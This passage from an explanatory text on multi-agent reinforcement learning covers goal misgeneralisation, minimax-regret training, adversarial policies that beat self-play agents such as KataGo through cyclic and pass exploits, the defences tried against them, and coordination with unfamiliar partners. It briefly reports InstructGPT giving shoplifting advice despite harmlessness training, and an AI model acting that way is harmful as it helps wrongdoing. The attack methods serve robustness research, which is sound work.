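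Each failure needs a different remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of reward. Improving the world model should make the agent more competent, but if the reward estimate is biased, the agent will also plan more effectively towards the wrong goal. A competent agent pursuing the wrong goal can do worse than one that does nothing. The sphere agent lost many points by following the anti-expert, whereas standing still or moving randomly would usually have scored 0 or 1.

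It can be hard to tell whether a real failure comes from a badly specified goal or from misgeneralisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a developer can specify a goal badly and the agent can then also misgeneralise it. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model that gave advice on shoplifting although its training was meant to make it harmless. The feedback was at fault if the people rating its answers had preferred helpful ones even when the question was harmful, but the model may have misgeneralised if they had seen few such questions. Shah and colleagues could not tell which had happened.

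### Why an explicit goal is not enough

In goal-conditioned training, the developer tells the agent what to pursue, but the agent still has to learn from training what its goal input means.

Suppose a warehouse robot receives the number 12 and learns to drive to shelf 12, which always stands in the north-east corner. The robot could have learned to treat the number as meaning either the shelf or the corner. If staff swap shelf 12 with another, the robot may drive to the north-east corner and deliver to the wrong shelf. Training it on hundreds of shelf numbers would not help if the shelves never moved, because both meanings would fit every delivery. Hindsight relabelling, which reuses failed trips as training examples for other goals, has the same limitation because the relabelled trips come from the same warehouse.

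The robot may also ignore the number if it can infer the destination from something else, such as the other robots in the loading-dock example. Varied goals make this less likely, provided that no other cue varies with them. A test with only one goal can't detect the problem. The StarCraft teams, for example, were only ever told to win, so their high win rates don't show whether they would have followed a different instruction.

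Some agents also choose intermediate targets on the way to a goal, and these targets can be wrong too. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates an agent's competence at reaching targets from the validity of the targets. It proposes a component that estimates whether a target is feasible and rejects it if not. This can remove impossible targets, but a feasible target may still not be what the developer wanted.

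### Training where the agent falls furthest short

If proxies survive because revealing situations are rare, a training program could look for those situations and repeat them. Minimax-regret training does this. For a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ (one particular layout of the environment), regret is the shortfall from the best possible return:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

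where $V$ is the expected return under the intended goal. An adversary, which is simply another part of the training program, selects levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them to reduce it. The best policy is the one whose largest regret is as small as possible.

Suppose a mouse is meant to find cheese but has learned to go to the corner where the cheese usually is. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese.

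| Level | Best possible return | Mouse's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversary picks the level where the cheese is outside the corner, so the mouse can learn that the corner doesn't matter. An adversary that looked for the lowest return might equally pick the level where the cheese is walled off and no mouse can learn anything.

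*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares this with ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 0.1% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.001 points per level on average. Training that ends with a policy within 0.01 of the best possible average could therefore produce this mouse, which will fail most of the time in a world where the cheese is usually elsewhere. The paper's first theorem generalises this example. It shows that ordinary training can produce such a policy, not that it always will.

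Their second theorem gives a guarantee for minimax-regret training. A policy that can observe the whole level could in principle act perfectly in every level, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. If training brings the maximum regret within $\varepsilon$ of zero, the policy's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore also in any mixture of levels it meets later. The bound is looser if the policy can't observe the whole level. The guarantee also requires that the adversary can produce the revealing levels and that the reward is correct in them.

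### Does it work in practice?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small mazes. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, so the mouse could learn to look for the dish. In the third, the mouse earned points by opening chests with keys. It mostly trained with few keys and many chests, so it could learn to collect keys for their own sake.

With ordinary training, the mouse learned the wrong goal in the corner and chest mazes unless at least about 10% of the training levels were revealing. In the dish maze, 1% was enough. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded with even less.

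The most successful combination used a method called ACCEL, which keeps levels with high regret and makes small changes to them to create new ones. A program that solved the mazes supplied the true best return for every level. This combination avoided goal misgeneralisation in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing. But developers rarely have a program that can calculate the best possible return, and in a complex task such a program might make the agent unnecessary.

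Without that help, the training program has to estimate regret. A simple estimate is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level minus its current average return there. Suppose a level has three chests and ten keys, but the mouse spends so long collecting keys that it has never opened more than one chest, and now always opens one. The estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is 2 (ignoring the time taken), so the adversary has no reason to choose this level. In the chest maze, ACCEL with this kind of estimate did worse than ordinary training.

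*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), which introduced the approach, estimated regret by letting a second agent try the same levels. It subtracted the learner's average return from the second agent's best. This avoids comparing the learner only with itself, but if both agents overlook the same thing, the estimate will still be too low.

The regret-based methods also failed when revealing levels were too rare for the adversary to find. When there were none, ACCEL succeeded only if its changes to levels could create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner, so a developer still has to build a simulator in which the cheese can move.

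In principle, the same approach could protect against misleading partners, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested it only on mice acting alone. The training program could treat the partner's behaviour as part of the level, and the adversary would then pair the sphere agent with an anti-expert. The agent can't know at the start whether its partner is reliable, so some regret would be unavoidable, but it could learn to stop following after the first penalty. The team that built the sphere agent suggested a simpler version, training with a wider range of partners.

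### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

A developer who can't vary the training situations enough would at least like to know which proxy the agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve agents had one training stage, and the other 96 had a second, in which all but a few had to find a different object. The researchers then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

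Training had never taught the agents to choose between objects, but their choices were largely consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ for each agent, and modelled the probability that the agent prefers $A$ to $B$ as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

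Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar maze, where an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A preference found in one experiment may therefore not hold in the next, even in simple mazes.

Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second, even when the two goals had nothing in common. If the goals shared a feature, such as being red, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could change the agents' final preferences considerably. If this also holds in larger systems, a developer who trains an agent among copies of itself and then fine-tunes it with people can't assume that fine-tuning will erase what the agent learned earlier.

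Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It used only a few hidden variables and worked well even for some kinds of training history it had not been fitted to. But their agents were also alone in their mazes. Few experiments have studied goal misgeneralisation with several agents, and even in the sphere experiment the partner was a scripted bot that did not learn. It is therefore largely unknown how often agents come to use copies of themselves as a guide to the goal.

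## Can a weak opponent beat a self-play champion?

An agent can pursue the goal its developer intended and still lose to an opponent unlike any it trained against. Researchers find such opponents by training an adversarial policy, which learns only to make one fixed agent fail, using legal actions. Adversarial policies have beaten strong self-play agents in simulated sports and in Go, even though the Go adversaries are weak enough for human amateurs to beat.

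### Winning without standing up

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked the humanoid and four-legged agents that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play. They froze each agent (the "victim") and trained a new opponent (the "attacker") against it. Because a frozen victim is part of the environment, the attacker faces a single-agent problem. The attacker could observe how the victim acted but had no access to its network. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training.

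In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker never stands up. It lies contorted on the ground, and the runner falls over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues "blinded" the runner by replacing the blocker's observed position with a fixed, typical one. The table gives the percentage of games the blocker won.

| | Normal runner | Blinded runner |
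|---|---|---|
| **Normal blocker** | 47 | 78 |
| **Adversarial blocker** | 86 | 1 |

When the runner couldn't see its opponent, it did worse against a normal blocker, but its success rate against the adversary rose from 14% to 99%. The adversary must therefore have been winning because of what the runner saw. A limp blocker and one that moved at random each won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the adversary's wins.

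In sumo wrestling, an agent that falls over loses immediately, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of games, one victim fell over trying to tackle it, but the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents against two other victims. The four-legged wrestlers were harder to exploit. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because an opponent with fewer joints controls less of what the victim observes.

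Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. But a runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to deal with a normal blocker. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the original had, this time by tripping the runners.

These humanoids were clumsy by human standards, so a more capable agent might not have such weaknesses. Go was a good test of this, since its self-play programs are much stronger than any human player.

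### How KataGo learns and searches

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, an open-source program, learns the game much as AlphaZero did, by combining a network with a search. Its network also learns to predict extra details, such as who will own each point, which speeds up training.

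The search builds a tree of possible continuations. On each "visit", it walks down the tree from the current position until it reaches a position it hasn't evaluated, and gets the network's estimate of the chance of winning from there. At each step of the walk it chooses the move $a$ with the highest score, roughly

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average estimate from earlier visits to move $a$, $P(a)$ is the probability the network gives the move, $n(a)$ is the number of visits to the move, $N$ is the number of visits to the position, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c$ is 1 and the position has had 900 visits. An untried move with a probability of 0.3 gets a bonus of 9, while one with a probability of 0.001 gets only 0.03. Since $Q$ is between 0 and 1, the search will try the first move at once and may not try the second for a long time.

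The search therefore mostly examines moves that the network already rates highly, and it evaluates them using the network's estimates. If the network is wrong about a whole type of position, the search averages many wrong estimates. It can correct the error only by following a line of play far enough to reach positions that the network evaluates correctly.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked the strongest KataGo network available when they ran their main experiments. They estimate that it played at the level of a top-100 European player without search, and that with 4,096 visits per move it was already much stronger than the best humans.

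### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary, starting from a randomly initialised network, on games against a frozen KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves in those games. They call this victim-play. In ordinary self-play, the search assumes that the opponent will play like the agent. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it looked for moves that work against KataGo in particular. An untrained adversary would have lost every game against the full program, so it first played early versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally later ones with more search.

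The first successful adversary exploited the way a game of Go ends. The game is over when both players pass in succession. The adversary secured one corner and left scattered stones in KataGo's much larger area. When KataGo passed, the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the scoring rules that KataGo had trained with, an area that still contains enemy stones doesn't count as territory, so the adversary won with its corner. It beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

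It's debatable whether this counts as beating KataGo at Go, because human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them. Wang and colleagues therefore added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

When they repeated the attack on this protected version, they found a more serious weakness. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary builds a group that KataGo surrounds, then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones in turn. KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring but doesn't use them, and losing it decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

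This "cyclic" adversary also beat KataGo without the added passing rule. It used 600 visits per move itself.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure is uncertain because few games were played, but the true rate is very probably above 50%. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, so more search is not a practical defence. The adversary's own search mattered less, and giving it more than 600 visits did not help.

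Training the cyclic adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one Nvidia V100 GPU, about 14% of the computation that Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's training took. In a later study, largely the same team put the share at 10% because they used a higher estimate for KataGo. Human amateurs beat the adversary, which beats KataGo, which beats human professionals, so the adversary is not simply a stronger player that learned more efficiently. Tournaments between ordinary strong programs would not have revealed this rock-paper-scissors cycle.

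Other superhuman programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary was still predicting KataGo's moves rather than theirs. People could also use the attack. One of Wang's co-authors, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, an enormous advantage. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several more programs.

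### What an attack measures

An adversary's win rate gives a lower bound on its victim's exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take each colour equally often, perfect play is worth 1/2. With 4,096 visits, KataGo averaged 0.027 against the cyclic adversary, so its exploitability was at least 0.5 − 0.027 = 0.473, close to the maximum of 0.5.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, developed approximate best response, a general method for finding such bounds. They freeze an agent and train an attacker that combines a network with search and uses the agent's own policy to predict its behaviour. In Leduc poker, which is small enough to calculate exact best responses, the trained attackers gained a total of 4.46 across the two seats against a learned policy, compared with 4.78 for exact best responses. In a larger poker game, against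 a simple policy that always calls, the attackers found only 69% of the possible gain, so the bound can be well below the true exploitability.

An attack can also fail without proving that the agent is safe. Timbers and colleagues attacked their own replica of AlphaZero at different points in its chess training. The attacker learned to beat an early version but not later ones. They suspect that sparse rewards were again the problem, because an attacker that never won against the later versions had nothing to learn from. In Go, their attacker beat the replica, but by exploiting how the software scores the end of the game. According to Wang and colleagues, a later version of this work reports that the attacker won 90% of games when the replica didn't use search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

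In games such as chess and Go, exploitability also cannot distinguish a brilliant program with a single losing line from one that resigns on the first move, because a perfect attacker beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how much training an attacker needs before it can exploit the agent. Training an attacker takes a lot of compute, though. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that uses less compute because it searches for situations where an agent goes wrong instead of training an opponent.

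### Three attempted defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, judged defences by three standards. A robust program should not lose through blunders that an ordinary human player would avoid, training an opponent that beats it should take a lot of computing power, and it should quickly become harder to beat when it searches more. For the second standard, an attacker can be compared with a copy of the program, which wins half its games and takes as much computing power to train as the original. An attacker that wins half its games with much less training has found a weakness.

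KataGo's developer had already tried the simplest defence, which was to add examples of the attack to the training data, a form of adversarial training. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-made positions showing the cyclic attack, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won only about 6% of games against KataGo without search, and none of 50 games when KataGo used 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

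Tseng and colleagues then attacked the networks from December 2023 and May 2024, and again found cyclic attacks that worked. Against the December network, they also found a different kind of attack, which they call the gift attack. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones in a position where KataGo would normally capture one in return. But a rule against repeating an earlier board position makes the recapture illegal, so a group that KataGo had effectively captured survives.

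For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues started with the 2022 KataGo network that Wang's team had attacked. In each of nine rounds, they trained it against the latest adversary in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest, then trained a new adversary against the result. Each new version usually beat the adversaries from previous rounds if it had at least 16 visits per move. The final version was still vulnerable to its own last adversary and to two others from outside those rounds. The training also made it worse at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the original network won 66% of its games against the final one.

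The third defence was a different type of network. KataGo and similar programs used convolutional networks, which analyse the board by combining patterns from small neighbourhoods. A ring of stones can cover much of the board, so a network that relies on local patterns might fail to recognise it. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program won two of three games against professionals, and *Adversarial policies in Go* rates it just short of superhuman with 32,768 visits, but a cyclic attack beat it too.

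The next table gives the results against the defended programs. Its last column compares the attacker's total training, including that of any earlier adversary it was based on, with the training of the program it attacked.

| Defence | Attacker | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
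| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | Last adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | New adversary, based on an early version of the original | 512 | 81% | 5% |
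| | New adversary, based on the original | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the transformer was trained for only 563 GPU days. The attacker was based on the original cyclic adversary, which had already taken 2,223 GPU days to train, and adapting it to the transformer took about 410 more.

All these programs also defend against cyclic attacks less reliably than humans. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur could stop the attacks almost every time by capturing the small group inside the ring before losing the ring.

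### Why does the weakness persist?

The transformer experiment shows that the weakness can occur without a convolutional network, but a network's design may still affect how severe it is. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared a convolutional network with one that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Both played the original cyclic adversary in 720 games that began with a cyclic pattern on the board. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of the time and the mixed one 23.91%. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's defences had also looked good until someone trained new adversaries against them.

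Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because playing only copies may discourage exploration. The network may then settle on a way of judging groups that works in ordinary games but fails badly for cyclic groups. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the research organisation FAR.AI's summary of the study, a KataGo developer similarly says that cyclic groups are rare in self-play, so the network gets little data about them, and what it learns from ordinary fights between groups doesn't carry over well enough.

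The results of Ju and colleagues suggest that the rarity of cyclic positions in training may matter more than self-play. They trained both of their networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play, and the convolutional one still lost most of its games from cyclic positions. These positions are presumably rare in human games too. If so, copying human play would not have prevented the problem, although training against a wider range of opponents might.

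Limited generalisation would also explain why adversarial training keeps falling short. Rings differ in size, in the number of empty points next to them, and in whether the group inside can survive. A human who understands the idea can handle most of these variations, but the developer argues that there are too many for a few examples to cover. Each adversary finds one or two gaps and isn't rewarded for finding more. When adversarial training closes those gaps, the next adversary finds others.

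The gift attack probably has a different cause. The developer found that changing the repetition rule did not change the network's estimates in these positions. The rule almost never affects the best move, so the network seems to have learned to ignore it. Search corrects this mistake more easily than the misjudged rings because the mistake becomes visible after two or three moves.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cyclic weakness inside KataGo's network. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, with the ring complete in one and open in the other. The network's internal activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26. Adversarial training changed the same channels in a similar way. This suggests where the network handles rings but doesn't explain the error. More recent interpretability work, such as *Explaining Chess and Go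 with Discovered Motifs* (2026), describes Go positions in terms of recurring patterns and shows KataGo's evaluations alongside them, but those evaluations may be wrong for cyclic positions.

### Did the defences achieve anything?

The defences did increase the compute needed for a successful attack. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU days and won 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU days and won 75%. The last adversary in the nine-round experiment took 7,337 GPU days and won 59%. Another adversary, which took only 1,401 GPU days, won 81% when the defended program used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. Wang and colleagues think that much more adversarial training might eventually make the compute needed to exploit KataGo impractical.

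Attackers can build on earlier work, though. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network started from the one that beat the May 2023 network, and the additional training took only about 290 GPU days. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training the defended versions of KataGo. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against an existing attack takes fairly little computing power, and that the bottleneck is finding enough different attacks to train on. They suggest faster attack methods, or training against a population of strategies, as in policy-space response oracles.

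The experiments also gave the attackers a considerable advantage. They could run KataGo's network on any position as often as they liked, while KataGo stayed the same. This is realistic for an open-source program, or for any product that an attacker can buy and test at home. Gleave and colleagues add that developers of safety-critical systems usually freeze a policy after validating it, so that retraining can't introduce new problems. An attacker who could play only a few games against a program that kept learning would find it much harder to discover a weakness. But once a weakness is known, others may be able to use it without access to the network, as the Go player did when he beat a bot run by strangers.

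The networks in these studies date from 2022 to May 2024. KataGo's training continued in 2025, according to its training site, so the win rates above may not apply to current versions.

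## Can agents trained with copies cooperate with strangers?

Someone had to train an opponent to find KataGo's weakness, but in cooperative games, self-play agents often fail even with partners who are trying to help. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains the difference with two small examples. In a competitive game, an agent plans for its opponent's best reply and expects to earn 3, but earns 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, the agent aims for a joint result worth 8, but both players get 1 if its partner makes a mistake. The apparent mistake may only mean that the partner learned a different way to do the same job.

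### The lever game

Hu and colleagues reduce the problem to a game with ten levers. Two players who have never met each pull one lever without seeing what the other does. If they pull the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise they receive nothing. Nine levers give a reward of 1.0 and one gives 0.9.

Self-play settles at random on one of the levers worth 1.0. Two copies of the same agent always choose the same lever and earn 1.0. Two agents from separate runs choose the same lever with probability 1/9, so they earn about 0.11 on average.

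With a stranger, the 0.9 lever is the better choice because it is the only one that stands out. Suppose the stranger pulls it with probability $y$ and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Pulling the 0.9 lever then earns $0.9y$ on average, and pulling any other lever earns $(1-y)/9$. The 0.9 lever is therefore better whenever $y$ is above about 0.11, or roughly a one-in-nine chance. If both players pull it, they earn 0.9, about eight times what self-play agents average with strangers. Self-play never learns this because, with a copy, the 0.9 lever always earns 0.1 less than agreeing on one of the others.

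The argument depends on the nine levers being indistinguishable. If they stood in a row, two people might well both pull the first one. Game theorists call such an obvious choice a focal point.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues' training method, Other-Play, applies the same reasoning to larger games. It uses the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling $\phi$ of the states, actions and observations that changes neither how the game works nor what it pays. Swapping two of the 1.0 levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. Self-play maximises $J(\pi,\pi)$, whereas Other-Play maximises

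$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi, \phi(\pi))\big]$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of all symmetries, each equally likely. The partner is still a copy, but the training program has shuffled its labels. An agent that pulls lever 3 now meets partners that pull each of the nine 1.0 levers equally often, so it earns 1/9. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever earns 0.9, because no symmetry moves that lever.

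A short proof shows why this is the right objective for strangers. Relabelling both players in the same way leaves the score unchanged, so for any symmetry $\phi'$,

$$J(\pi, \phi(\pi)) = J\big(\phi'(\pi), \phi'(\phi(\pi))\big)$$

If $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are random and independent, their combination is also a random symmetry, independent of $\phi'$. The Other-Play score is therefore the average score of two players who each choose their labels at random, like two firms whose training runs break ties differently. Hu and colleagues conclude that if one firm uses Other-Play, the other can't do better with any other method, provided the game has no labels the firms could agree on.

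Other-Play can't break a tie between symmetric options, so on a road without markings two strangers still block each other half the time. Someone also has to list the symmetries in advance. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) uses a two-stage version of the lever game to show that several solutions can be equally good without being relabellings of each other, in which case Other-Play needs an extra rule to choose among them.

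### Hanabi with other agents and with people

In Hanabi, players build five coloured stacks of cards in numerical order, for up to 25 points, and three wrong plays end the game. They can see everyone's cards except their own. A player can give a hint that points out all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand, but hints are limited, so agents learn to use them to convey more than colour or number. In one of Hu and colleagues' pairings, an agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner, trained in a separate run, took it to mean "play your second card".

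The colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three random seeds. Two of the methods also trained the agents to predict whether their cards were playable.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
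| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play greatly improved cross-play and barely reduced self-play performance. Card prediction alone improved cross-play even more, probably because it encouraged agents to rely on the literal meaning of hints. Other-Play prevents agents from using "red" as a code word, but they can still use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and at least one agent did.

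Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to each play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all three lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and did so in 85% of games. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents from runs that differed only in the random seed, so good cross-play between runs of one method is poor evidence that an agent can play with people.

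### How to read a cross-play matrix

Researchers usually display such results as a matrix, with a row for each first player and a column for each second player. The matrix below uses invented numbers to show how many soups each pairing of four agents from separate runs delivers.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1** | 20 | 19 | 2 | 13 |
| **Run 2** | 18 | 20 | 3 | 13 |
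| **Run 3** | 2 | 3 | 20 | 11 |
| **Run 4** | 13 | 13 | 10 | 12 |

The self-play scores on the diagonal average 18, and the cross-play scores elsewhere average 10. Runs 1 and 2 form a block of high scores, so they have probably learned compatible habits, while run 3 has learned different ones. Run 4 has the best average with the others, but a developer who looked only at the diagonal would discard it because its self-play score is the worst. Hu and colleagues' matrix for Other-Play in Hanabi contains a real block of high scores, in which the agents with the simplest networks cooperate almost perfectly with each other.

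High scores in every pairing can mean that the agents adapt well, or that every training run happened to learn the same convention, such as always walking clockwise around a kitchen. Also testing the agents with people, or with agents trained by other methods, helps distinguish the two.

Low scores off the diagonal are ambiguous too, because they can come from clashing conventions or from gaps in what the agents saw during training. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second case with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice presses one of several buttons, and a numbered bulb lights up. Whichever button she presses, the number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so the pair need no convention. Yet self-play pairs failed when the researchers swapped partners, because each Bob had seen only the bulbs that his own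 Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every self-play Alice.

### Cooking with people

Larger studies with people have mostly used Overcooked. In Carroll and colleagues' simplified version, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens, and used half of them to train a network to imitate the players. One agent learned to cook alongside this imitation, while others learned by self-play or in a population of agents.

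Sixty people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent that had trained with the imitation scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). It scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two agents in the remaining two kitchens.

In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one and waited beside it while the human filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everyone would walk in one direction, and kept colliding with the human until the human gave way. The differences between agents were smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits.

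Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to get the same benefit without recording anyone. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents in separate self-play runs and keeps an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. A new agent then learns to cooperate with all 96 versions, which no longer change. The separate runs produce partners with different conventions, and the earlier versions add less skilled ones.

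In the Fictitious Co-Play study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents and kitchens. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with an imitation of humans (p < 0.001 in each case). People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others. However, the imitation of humans was based on only half of the five games recorded per kitchen, so the study doesn't show that training with varied partners would still work better than training with an imitation based on plenty of human data.

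Training with the bad partners was essential. In simulation with an imitation of a human, the agent's team made 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with the finished versions. With an untrained partner, the team made 8.6 deliveries, compared with 1.0.

### Does Overcooked test coordination at all?

Unskilled partners represent unskilled people in training, but they also expose the agent to far more situations, because they leave plates in odd places and block corridors. Carroll and colleagues had considered whether this wider range of situations could explain their results, but thought it unlikely. Gessler and colleagues tested the idea directly. They trained ten agents by self-play, repeatedly paired them up, saved situations from those games and used them as starting points for further self-play. No agent trained with a partner from another run.

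| Kitchen | Standard self-play | Standard cross-play | New starting points, self-play | New starting points, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the other two kitchens, agents from separate runs already cooperated almost perfectly. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the gap in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar situations, and that the game is unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers. The evidence is strong for Forced Coordination, but a gap of 71 points remained in Coordination Ring. The borrowed situations also reflect the other agents' habits, such as where they leave plates, so the agents may have learned a little about each other's conventions.

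If unfamiliar situations are the main problem, varying the kitchen might work as well as varying the partner. Carroll and colleagues suggested this experiment in 2019, and Jha, Carvalho and colleagues carried it out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). They trained agents by ordinary self-play in kitchens drawn from about $10^{17}$ possible layouts, leaving out the five standard ones. In 100 kitchens that no agent had seen, agents trained on a single kitchen with Fictitious Co-Play or another method, E3T, scored zero. They had apparently learned routines such as walking to the third square from the left, which are useless when the pot has moved. The agents trained on many kitchens did far better.

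Jha and colleagues also had 80 people play in two of the standard kitchens. The agents trained on many kitchens had not trained in these two, but they outscored Fictitious Co-Play, which had (p < 0.001). They scored lower than E3T, which had also trained there, with a partner whose actions were partly random. But people rated them as more cooperative than E3T, especially when the agents had done a little extra self-play in the test kitchen. They collided with people less often, and Jha and colleagues suggest that stepping aside led them to deliver fewer soups when the human's plan was poor.

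These results weaken the idea that self-play itself makes agents bad partners. But Jha and colleagues' kitchens follow the original rules, so their agents may mainly have overcome the lack of experience that Gessler and colleagues identified. Varying the kitchen also can't settle a convention that is equally arbitrary in every kitchen, such as which cook steps left when two meet.

### Diplomacy from scratch

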